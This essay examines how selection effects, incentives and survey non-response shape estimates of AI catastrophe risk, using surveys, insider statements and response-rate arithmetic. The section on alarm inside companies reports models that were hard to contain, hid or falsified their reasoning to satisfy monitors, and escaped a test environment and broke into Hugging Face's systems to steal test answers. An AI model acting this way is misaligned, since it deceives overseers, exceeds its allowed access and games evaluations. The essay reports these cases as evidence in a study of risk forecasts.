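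|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% |
| Bensinger, May 2021 | 44 | Future drastically worse through too little technical safety research | 20% | 30% |
| Bensinger, May 2021 | 44 | Future drastically worse because AI systems don't do what their deployers wanted | 30% | 40% |
| Summit, February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

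Bensinger had predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a probability above 10% when asked something close to his first question. Among respondents from those organisations, 58% did. He had worked in the field for years but overestimated how much his colleagues agreed with him.

*Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with safety experts from 2023 and early 2024, included no one from MIRI. The interviewer had approached some of its staff, but none were available. He had looked for a diversity of opinions and backgrounds, but noted that everyone he asked was at least somewhat convinced that AI is an existential risk. A reader complained that nearly all of them worked at AI companies or Open Philanthropy, or were close allies or grantees of Open Philanthropy, and that this network was more optimistic than its rivals. Another replied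 that "representative" has no obvious meaning here. A sample could weight researchers equally, by influence, or by how good their judgement is. These choices give different answers, and the last requires someone to decide whose judgement is good.

### Which arguments get made

Even a perfectly balanced group has to work with the arguments available to it. The forecaster Nuño Sempere thinks these are lopsided, because a small, intelligent community has put a lot of time into arguments for AI risk and no community has put the same effort into arguments against it.

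Colleagues in his forecasting group, Samotsvety, compare the situation to Christian apologetics. Far more people work full-time on defending Christianity than on refuting it, so a fair-minded newcomer who reads everything will find that believers have an answer to each common objection. Similarly, someone who hears the case for AI risk and puts the chance at one in a million is unlikely to spend years in the field arguing against it. The group's examples include neuroscientists who doubt that larger networks will produce the relevant abilities, and engineers who think AI progress is slow, an objection that now looks much weaker. When pressed for their reasons on the spot, such people will give ones that safety researchers have heard before and can rebut, but they might make a much stronger case after years of work on the same objections.

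Sempere adds that proponents of AI risk meet their critics one at a time. Each newcomer has a different objection, and a well-prepared proponent can answer it. Ten sceptics with ten objections could all be persuaded without any of them hearing the other nine objections. Sempere would rather weigh all the evidence on both sides together. He also suspects social pressure, because people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI after moving.

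The same selection can affect how researchers interpret experimental results. Transformer quotes researchers who fear that work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, could repeat the mistakes of ape-language research 50 years ago. Scientists then hoped to find language and read too much into what the animals did. Researchers who are concerned about AI may likewise read too much into a model's odd behaviour. Companies can create the opposite pressure. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the bar for claims about how good AI will be was much lower than the bar for discussing the downsides.

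Members of Samotsvety point out that defenders of evolution, who were right, also built up large stocks of replies to creationists. The same imbalance would have discredited many young scientific theories that were later accepted. It does undermine the inference from "our side wins the arguments" to "our side is correct", for the same reason that rehearsal weakens Goldman's test of arguments. It casts less doubt on an experiment that a sceptic can rerun. Sempere puts the chance of doom at about 10%. He was criticising estimates such as 80% by 2070, and he concedes that he was partly arguing with a worldview he absorbed between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody still holds.

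### Who gives a number

Most people who have heard of AI risk have never put a percentage on it. Someone who dismisses the idea has no reason to work one out. They also haven't studied the subject, because they don't think the risk is high, so few people would ask them for an estimate. A reader who collects published estimates is therefore partly selecting for people who think the risk is high.

Requiring experts to prove they are serious makes this worse. In one online exchange about such estimates, a participant said he paid attention only to people who had shown they could reason seriously about weird futures, and that he couldn't think of any who put the risk below 10%. Another participant, who worked on these risks, replied that sensible people who expect the future to be fairly normal, or think nobody can influence it, won't bother to demonstrate that skill. He said he had never shown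 he could reason about tax policy either, because he thought other things mattered more. He also named several people with estimates under 10% who he thought met the test.

Researchers may also lower the estimates they state publicly. Bensinger argued that people who call a danger unlikely but worth attention sound like sober scientists, while those who call it likely sound like cranks, so pessimists keep quiet or understate their figures. One researcher noticed that he gave lower numbers than usual to people he thought would be put off by high ones. If this were the main effect, anonymous surveys should give higher figures than public statements. Bensinger's anonymous survey did, but three earlier ones gave lower figures than his, so the evidence is mixed.

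### Status and money

A blunter charge is that safety researchers say the risk is high because their jobs, and their standing among colleagues, depend on it.

The usual reply is that anyone who wanted to be rich or famous would do something else. Engineers who can do safety research could often earn far more by making AI more capable. MATS pays fellows $5,000 a month plus housing and meals, and 30% of the alumni in the earlier survey would have taken part without a stipend. At least three professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families.

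This reply is more convincing about why people join the field than about why they stay. People who gave up a good salary to enter it probably did believe in the danger, as selection by belief predicts. But once in the field, they have rent to pay and colleagues whose respect they want, and earning less than a builder doesn't remove either motive. The summit survey is slight evidence against the crudest version of the charge. Attendees leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, the danger most associated with the field, and wanted more spent on preventing people from using AI to seize power. A group that only wanted to protect its funding might have asked for more of both. But the question didn't make clear whether the total budget was fixed, and the shift away from preventing AI takeover came entirely from attendees who expected advanced AI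 later.

### Early concern as a sign of judgement

Selection by belief may not be only a defect, since some people may have joined early because they saw something that others missed. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Someone who took up the subject in 2010 had to believe that AI might become extremely powerful within a few decades, at a time when it could do very little and voicing that belief was bad for an academic career. AI has since advanced far enough to make the belief look shrewd, which is a reason not to dismiss these researchers' judgment merely because they held the belief before they joined the field.

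Early entrants had little to gain by joining the field, so their concern is stronger evidence of conviction than the concern of someone who joins now, when fellowships exist and hundreds of people compete for each post.

However, they were mostly right about AI becoming powerful. That it will escape human control is a separate prediction, and many people who expected rapid progress, including some who founded AI companies, were much more hopeful about the result. The details of the early case have also held up less well than its conclusion about capabilities. Sempere notes that MIRI began its work in the 2000s with a picture of AI that doesn't much resemble today's deep learning, and he is unsure which of the old concerns still apply.

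Hindsight adds another selection effect. At any time, small groups worry about many technologies, and people later remember the groups whose technology took off. Early concern is evidence of good judgement about catastrophe only if people with good judgement were more likely to worry early than people drawn to apocalyptic ideas. Researchers could test this by comparing early and late entrants' predictions on questions about AI that have since been resolved, such as when models would pass particular tests and which safety problems would appear in practice.

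## Who builds AI, and in what sense they are optimists

AI builders have a reputation as optimists, which can mean that they expect powerful AI soon or that they expect it to turn out well. A person can hold either opinion without the other. Expecting powerful AI sooner raises the estimated chance of a catastrophe by any given date, because the AI would have more time to do harm. Expecting it to turn out well lowers that estimate.

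For a question with a deadline, the estimate is roughly a product:

P(catastrophe by 2050) = P(powerful AI by 2050) × P(catastrophe by 2050 | powerful AI by 2050)

Suppose well-informed people give a 50% chance that powerful AI arrives by 2050 and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does. Their overall estimate is 10%. Builders who differ only in expecting AI sooner might say 80% and 20%, which gives 16%. If they are also more hopeful about the result, they might say 80% and 10%, which gives 8%. If a survey collected only the overall estimate, builders would look fairly neutral, although they disagree with other informed people about both probabilities.

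Optimism about how fast AI will advance affects risk estimates much less when the question has no deadline. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2080 can both give it a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. The conference authors surveyed in 2023 mostly answered questions without deadlines, so their estimates mainly reflect how they think AI will turn out.

Opinions about how fast AI will progress and how well it will turn out can affect each other. A person who expects very fast progress may expect a worse result because people would have less time to learn how to control the systems.

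### The two-decade gap

The argument that AI research attracts optimists concerns only optimism about how fast AI will progress. AI Impacts looked for this effect in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection of published predictions. Researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, gave a median date for human-level AI about two decades earlier than other AI researchers. Those researchers in turn gave earlier dates than people outside the field. The samples were small, with 13 statements since 2000 from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, and 12 from futurists and everyone else.

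These predictions predate today's language models, so the dates themselves are of little use now, but the reasoning about the gap is still useful. Selection may explain only part of the two-decade gap. Wishful thinking could also have made AGI researchers' dates earlier, as could the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long one's own projects will take. AI Impacts therefore thinks the selection bias is probably no larger than the gap.

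The "probably" is needed because expertise could also have moved the forecasts in either direction. AGI researchers might have seen real signs of progress that others missed, in which case knowledge explains some of the gap. But they might also have understood the difficulties better, and then the selection bias could be larger than the gap. For example, if selection made their forecasts 30 years too early and knowledge of the difficulties made them 10 years later, the gap would be 20 years.

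AI Impacts concluded that published forecasts were probably too early, by on the order of decades. Recent events make this harder to believe. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports forecasts from experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. The median expert saw a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is 4% a year. About a year later, a mathematician at Anthropic, which makes Claude, used an unreleased version of the model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems.

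The panel also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at programming. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a very hard programming test would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, an OpenAI model scored 33% on one set of the test's problems.

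Most of the panel's forecasts had been far more conservative than what the leaders of AI companies were saying about imminent superintelligence. Two questions are a small sample, and people are more likely to write about failed forecasts than successful ones. But the results suggest that some of the builders' optimism about the speed of progress was based on knowledge. They provide little evidence about whether builders are right to be hopeful, if they are, about the outcome.

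### Do builders expect a good outcome?

Someone can build AI because they expect it to turn out well and still think there is a large chance of a terrible outcome. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Elon Musk put the chance of doom at around 20% and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. Both run companies that build AI, and their figures are not far from the safety summit's median of 25%. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These are famous people whose opinions journalists like to quote, so their views show how much builders differ but not what a typical builder thinks.

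A person can think AI is very dangerous and still build it. Some may expect benefits large enough to justify the risk. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of some 4,260 AI researchers said AI has more benefits than risks. Any of those 54% could also have put the chance of catastrophe at 10%.

Others may think somebody will build it anyway. Suppose an engineer believes the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careless rival leads the field and 18% if a more careful company does. She has a reason to join the careful company even though she thinks the risk is enormous. If many builders reason like this, companies will be full of people who trust their own company more than its rivals, but this selection could have little effect on their average estimate of the risk.

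AI researchers' median risk estimates in surveys are lower than those of the summit's guests, which is some evidence that researchers are optimistic about outcomes. But the guests were unusually worried, so the comparison can't show that builders are more hopeful than other informed people.

### Salary, equity and self-justification

Builders' opinions could also change after they join. A salary gives an employee a reason to avoid any conclusion that would oblige them to quit. They might do this without lying, by reading fewer papers about the risks or by accepting reassuring arguments much more quickly than worrying ones.

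Employees who own shares in an AI company have a financial reason to be optimistic about both the speed of AI progress and its outcomes. The shares gain value when investors expect the company's models to become very powerful, and lose value if the public or the government becomes frightened enough to restrict the company. Employees also have to survive to use the money, so they assume there will be no catastrophe whenever they plan how to spend it. Someone who makes many such plans may start to overestimate the chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

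People who build AI can have a motive to be optimistic about it even without a financial stake. Someone who has spent five years making AI more capable would like to believe those years were well spent, which is easier if they also believe AI will be good for people.

All of these act after someone takes the job, so in principle they leave different traces from selection at entry:

| Mechanism | When the difference in opinion appears | What happens after the person leaves |
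|---|---|---|
| Selection at entry | Before the first day of work | It remains |
| Salary | During employment | It fades once the pay stops |
| Equity | Once the person holds shares | It fades when they sell, perhaps years later |
| Self-justification | Gradually, as the years of work add up | It may remain, because the past work still needs defending |

Telling them apart would require surveying the same employees when they are hired, a few years later, and after they leave. No company seems to have published such a survey.

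Departures can also make a company's staff more optimistic on average. The most worried employees have the strongest reason to leave a company that builds AI, whereas in the safety field people who stop worrying have less reason to stay. Suppose ten employees out of a hundred put the risk at 50% and the other ninety put it at 5%. The average is 9.5%. If five of the worried ones quit, the average among those who remain is 7.4%. If those five then explain publicly why they left, outsiders will hear more alarm from people who have worked at the company, even though its remaining staff are less worried on average than before.

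### The July statement

Three events in 2026 revealed an unusual amount about what people inside AI companies think. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, those that build the most capable models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said there was a real risk of AI advancing beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, especially once AI can do AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among those who signed. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,300 signers by September.

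The signers gave no probabilities, and they asked for less than some headlines implied. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause" but that they were concerned about how the technology was advancing. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% could reasonably want a way to slow down if necessary, because even a small chance of catastrophe can justify a precaution.

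The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signers. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Their jobs ranged from alignment (the work of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) to pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a model. A recruiter and a public-sector account executive also signed. So concern extended beyond safety teams, though nearly half the signers worked at Anthropic.

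Dividing these numbers by the size of each company wouldn't give the share of staff who are worried. Google employs well over 100,000 people, most of whom don't work on its most advanced models, so the share depends on which employees are counted. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, distrusted the government, or not got round to signing. Employees could also have felt pressure to sign. At Anthropic, signing meant publicly agreeing with the chief executive and several co-founders, which is easier than contradicting them.

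The opinions of employees who don't sign matter more than those of the signers. Suppose 500 of a company's 4,000 employees sign, and their average estimate of the risk is 20%. If the other 3,500 also average 20%, so does the company. If they average 1%, the company's average is 3.4%, even though the list of signatures is the same.

### Coxon's resignation and the replies

In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. In posts quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also said executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. If he is right, their public estimates of the risk are lower than what they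 believe.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said he thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

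Fortune compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 10% chance that humanity would lose control of advanced AI, causing extinction or something similarly severe. The numbers are close, but Hubinger's covers only ten years. To reach 10% overall, he would have to put the risk from powerful AI at 12.5% if he thinks it is 80% likely to arrive in that time, or at 33% if he thinks it is 30% likely. He doesn't give that likelihood in his post, so a reader can't tell how much of his alarm comes from optimism about how soon powerful AI will arrive.

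Most of those who gave figures were also safety researchers. Hubinger works on alignment. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June and backed Coxon's account, wrote that his day job had been to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone. They work or worked for companies that build AI, but their estimates belong with those of other safety researchers and were subject to many of the same selection effects. Coxon himself was a builder, so his resignation is more informative about builders than most of the replies to it.

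Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, wrote that Coxon's view was common among her peers. She is probably right about her peers, but people choose their friends and often their teams. An employee who thought Coxon was talking nonsense also had little to gain from saying so to millions of frightened people.

### The November report

In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted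 safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

People who talk to reporters about their employer are usually unhappy about something, and "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Their accounts are therefore weak evidence of what the average employee believes, since even two dozen sources cannot speak for thousands of colleagues. They are better evidence of what happened in a test, because one well-placed source can reliably report that a model concealed its reasoning.

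An anonymous poll of a random sample of staff could settle what the average employee believes, if the response rate were published. No such poll seems to exist, though the companies have complete lists of their employees from which to draw the sample.

### What 25 researchers said in interviews

Interviews can show how builders reason. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that can do AI research. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to, nine were at universities, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, mainly because it would speed up all the other risks.

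The company researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path to such systems through steady improvement. University researchers more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce a groundbreaking idea, partly because nobody can recognise one in advance. Most of the participants who accepted that AI might improve itself but weren't very concerned about it were also academics. In this small sample, then, people who were more optimistic about the speed of progress tended to be more worried.

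The participants explained the divide in several ways. A former company researcher thought it came from experience, because people inside the companies had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Some company researchers attributed it to selection, since "deep believers" often leave universities to join the companies. Sceptics pointed out that companies answer to investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do.

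Academics face social pressure too. One professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. A doctoral student said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds ever better AI, risked being thought a crackpot, but company researchers said their leaders encouraged them to discuss it. Academics may therefore be more worried than they admit, while company staff may feel they ought to take the idea seriously.

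If researchers who expect explosive progress do move from universities to companies, the mix of views changes in both places. Suppose 20 of 100 university researchers expect explosive progress, and ten of them leave for companies. The share at the university falls from 20% to 11%, and the share at the companies rises unless everyone there already agreed. The two groups' views diverge even though nobody has changed their mind. So university researchers would not be a neutral check on company researchers, because they include the people who chose to stay.

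The sample has its own selection problem. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14% agreed. They found some by searching for papers on terms such as "recursive self-improvement", and ten through recommendations and contacts made at MATS, the safety fellowship, which also funded the study. So people who dismiss the whole subject are probably missing. The interviewers did look for people who disagreed, and they make no claim about what AI researchers in general believe.

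The four who had left companies no longer drew a salary there, and they had mixed views about how clear the path was. This is consistent with employment making people more confident about progress, but also with people leaving when their confidence drops, and four people are far too few to choose between the two explanations.

### Knowledge, hiring or publicity

There are three common explanations for the alarm inside companies, and they have very different implications for how seriously an outsider should take it.

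The alarm may come from private knowledge. Company staff see new models months before anyone else, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis confirmed that the unreleased ones are remarkably capable. Mills's sources also said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, insiders have evidence about danger as well as speed, and their estimates deserve extra weight. But some of what worried them was public. Shortly before the July statement, OpenAI publicly disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test.

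A company could check how much private knowledge affects how worried its employees are about AI risk by comparing those who can use its strongest models with colleagues who joined at the same time and can't. If the employees with access are much more worried, access is probably the reason.

The second explanation is that AI companies hire many people who were already worried about AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over concerns about safety, so the company presumably attracts worried applicants, and it supplied the most signatures in July. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September, had written an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016. In September he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. His background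 explains why he is worried, and hiring people like him can make a group's estimates high, but something else must have made him more worried than before.

The third explanation is that the warnings are marketing. A company that says its product might overpower humanity is also saying that the product is extremely powerful. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many people took the post for either a terrible blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". Drake Thomas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, replied that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Thomas's offer was hypothetical, so Zeteo reasonably asked whether they would really give up their equity once the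 share sale had made them rich.

The charge is most plausible for executives, whose public statements have shifted with the politics of the time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged the US Senate to require licences for AI in 2023, but by 2025 he was telling lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). In 2026 he praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. His view of the danger may have changed that much, but his company's interests changed too. His record also shows that a company can benefit from reassuring people about AI as easily as from alarming them.

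The other warnings are harder to explain as marketing. By Goldman's reasoning, a warning is evidence to the extent that the speaker would have been less likely to give it without believing it. Coxon called his employers irresponsible and quit. Hubinger told prospective investors that the company had no plan for controlling what it was trying to build. Mills's sources, who complained that executives would put profit before safety, stayed anonymous and so gained no fame. OpenAI also paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The pause was probably expensive, although a company might do the same to repair its reputation.

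Publicity can distort what outsiders hear even when everyone is sincere. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI also replied in September, calling the pace of progress terrifying but writing that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction. When Zeteo collected the posts, his had about 500,000 views, while Hubinger's, with its figure of more than 10%, had 40 million.

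## Who is invited to surveys and who answers

Publicity skews surveys less than it skews social media, because a survey counts a researcher with an unremarkable opinion as much as one whose post gets 40 million views. But surveys have their own selection effects, since the organisers choose whom to invite and most of those people never answer.

Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked the audience at a Harvard University event a question about extinction, adapted from the 2023 survey of AI authors. Before the event, the audience's median answer fell in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%. The AI authors had given a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The Harvard question was worded slightly differently and was asked more than two years later, but the audience was also self-selected,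 according to the paper. People at a public event are clearly not a sample of experts, but lists of experts can also be selective, in ways that are harder to notice.

### The lists of names

A sampling frame is the list from which a survey's organisers choose whom to invite. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues listed everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 of the roughly 21,800 people on the list and wrote to them all, but only 18,459 of the addresses worked.

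A team at University College London (UCL) used a much longer list for a survey in June and July 2024, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). They took names from arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. They collected 43,325 papers from January 2020 to February 2024 in four categories: AI, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. The papers had 165,226 authors, and the team invited 99,516 of them at random.

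The UCL list covers a broader range of people. It could include a sociologist who studies AI, or someone who once co-wrote a paper on using machine learning to spot crop disease. Three quarters of respondents said their job mostly involved AI, and another fifth said it somewhat did.

Neither team chose people for their opinions about catastrophe, so any selection by belief at this stage comes from who publishes. Both lists leave out engineers who build models at AI companies but don't write papers, safety researchers who write mainly for online forums, and people who decided against a career in AI because the technology frightened or bored them. Someone who published in 2020 and then quit in alarm could be on the UCL list, but not on a list of authors from 2022.

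The choice of conferences seems to matter little. The 2022 survey covered only NeurIPS and ICML. When Grace and colleagues added the other four venues a year later, researchers who had published there held similar opinions to those who had published at the original two. But all six venues attract people with similar careers, so we can learn little from this comparison about what people with other careers think.

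### Three response rates for one survey

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Katja Grace wrote to defend AI Impacts' own survey, puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4%. The UCL paper says 7.6%. Both figures are correct but measure different things. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 5,318 (5.3%) finished it. The team analysed 4,260 responses (4.3%), keeping only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form.

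A fair comparison has to use the same stage for both surveys:

| | Authors' survey, 2023 | UCL survey, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 18,459 working addresses | 99,516 addresses |
| Opened or started | 3,270 (17.7%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | 2,650 (14.4%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Counted as respondents | 2,778 (15.0%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |
| Payment | $50 | None |

The authors' survey did better at every stage, though the table slightly exaggerates its lead. The survey's percentages exclude addresses that didn't work, while the UCL percentages include any dead addresses on the list.

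Payment probably explains much of the difference. Grace and colleagues first tested the survey on two groups, each with 5% of the addresses, and offered $50 to only one. The group offered money answered at a substantially higher rate, so they offered everyone $50, or an equivalent gift to charity, for a survey that took a median of about 16 minutes. They also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. The UCL team paid nothing and sent two reminders.

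AI Impacts also complained that the UCL team had not been open about how it chose whom to survey, and did not appear to have reported any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias. The March 2026 paper explains where the names came from, which addresses the first complaint. Its only comment on non-response is that some self-selection is likely, because people interested in such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

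### Why 3% and 5% don't conflict

The two surveys have a reputation for contradicting each other. The authors' survey asked everyone to assume that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to estimate the likelihood of various long-run results. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%. Each person also got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. The median was 5% for future AI advances causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", 5% for the same outcome within a hundred years, and 10% for that outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI.

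The median answer was higher for extinction from loss of control (10%) than for extinction from any AI advance (5%), even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so can't be more likely than all of them together. Of the 661 people who answered about loss of control, 51% gave at least 10%, compared with 47% of the 1,321 who answered about any AI advance. That four-point gap could easily be chance. It moved the median from 5% to 10% because people tend to answer in round numbers and the two shares fall on either side of half.

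The UCL team asked whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, instead of asking for probabilities, and 87% said that the benefits do or that the two are balanced. It also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%, while existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

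The paper presents the 3% as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term dangers. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team answers, "Our survey suggests not". That doesn't follow from the data, because the 3% is a share of people and the 5% is a probability. Suppose a hundred researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% and all think that a flood of fake news is nearly certain. They might all name misinformation as their greatest worry. Existential risk would then get 0% in the UCL survey and 5% in the survey that produced the 5% figure, from the same people with the same opinions.

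In their survey of AI authors, Grace and colleagues listed 11 scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. Respondents were most concerned about false information, such as deepfakes, which 86% said deserved substantial or extreme concern. Respondents from the same pool gave median probabilities of 5% to 10% for extinction or a similar outcome.

The 87% is no better as evidence that researchers think catastrophe is unlikely. In the authors' survey, 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

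The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI such as superintelligence (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these come to at most 12%, because one answer could go into as many as three categories. Some answers about malicious use may also have concerned mass death, which would raise the total.

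O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. Their data make this doubtful, since 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and only 24% disagreed, although the survey did not define the term. The 3.4% figure does show that few AI researchers treat extinction as the main worry, so the field as a whole differs in this respect from the guests at a safety summit.

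### How non-response changes a percentage

Suppose the organisers of a survey invite 1,100 researchers, of whom 200 are concerned about AI catastrophe and 900 are not. If 30% of the concerned researchers and 10% of the others answer, the organisers get 60 replies from the first group and 90 from the second. They will report that 40% of researchers are concerned, when the true figure is 18%.

The general formula is:

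true share = r ÷ (r + k × (1 − r))

Here r is the reported share, and k is how many times as likely concerned people are to answer. With r at 40% and k at 3, this gives 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 1.8), or 18%. Other values of k give:

| How much likelier concerned people are to answer | True share behind a reported 40% |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 57% |
| Equally likely | 40% |
| 1.5 times | 31% |
| Twice | 25% |
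| 3 times | 18% |
| 5 times | 12% |

The response rate doesn't appear in the formula, so a survey that 4% of people answered and one that 15% answered would be equally wrong if k were 3 in both. A high response rate helps because it limits how large k can be. If 90% of those invited answer, and at least half of those invited are unconcerned, then at least 80% of the unconcerned must have answered and k can't be more than 1.25, whereas with a 15% response rate k could have almost any value.

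A small difference in willingness to respond could overturn the survey's main results. In the survey, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If such people were 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be just under half, and the true median would be below 5%. The median might fall only to 3% or 4%, but it would no longer be true that the typical AI researcher says at least 5%.

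Bias in who answers is much less likely to overturn other findings. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something as bad. Even if such people were three times as likely to answer, between 17% and 26% of all the authors would hold that view, which is far too many to call a fringe. In the UCL survey, 9% thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits. They would make up half of the researchers on the list only if they were about a tenth as likely to answer as the rest.

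### The evidence against a large bias

About 85% of the authors with working addresses didn't answer. The true share who would give a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome could be anywhere from 9%, if none of those who didn't answer would, to 94%, if all of them would. The responses alone can't narrow this range, so the case for the survey depends on what is known about why people didn't answer.

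Grace and colleagues tried to stop people from deciding whether to respond based on the topic. The invitation said the survey was about "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. But it did include the organisers' names and affiliations and a link to earlier surveys, so recipients could find out more. AI Impacts replies that the linked documents didn't emphasise extinction, and that invitations with different logos and affiliations got similar response rates.

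About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end of the survey, and the average question got an answer from 96% of those who saw it. AI Impacts considers a worst case in which the least worried 5% dropped out before the end and the least worried 5% of the remainder skipped the extinction question, and finds that the median answer to that question would still have been 5% had they all answered. It also argues that if sceptics were avoiding the survey because of its questions about extinction, many more people would have quit on reaching them.

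This is good evidence about people who opened the survey. Another 492 looked at it and left without answering anything. They could have seen at most the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. But about 15,200 people, or 82% of those with working addresses, never opened the survey. Their reasons could be quite different, and we can't infer them from dropout rates.

Safety researchers were probably more eager than most to take part, and a few wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people, which puts a rough upper limit on the share who were safety researchers. Even if all of that 10.3% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, removing them would lower the share of respondents at or above 5% from 58% to 53%, so the median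 would not change.

Some researchers may also refuse to take part because they dislike this sort of survey. Grace knows of a few, and a tiny informal poll suggested they could be about 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts there are so many. If they were 10% and all put the risk below 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true share of researchers who put the risk at 5% or more would again be 53%. It would fall below half, to about 49%, only if both problems were as large as assumed.

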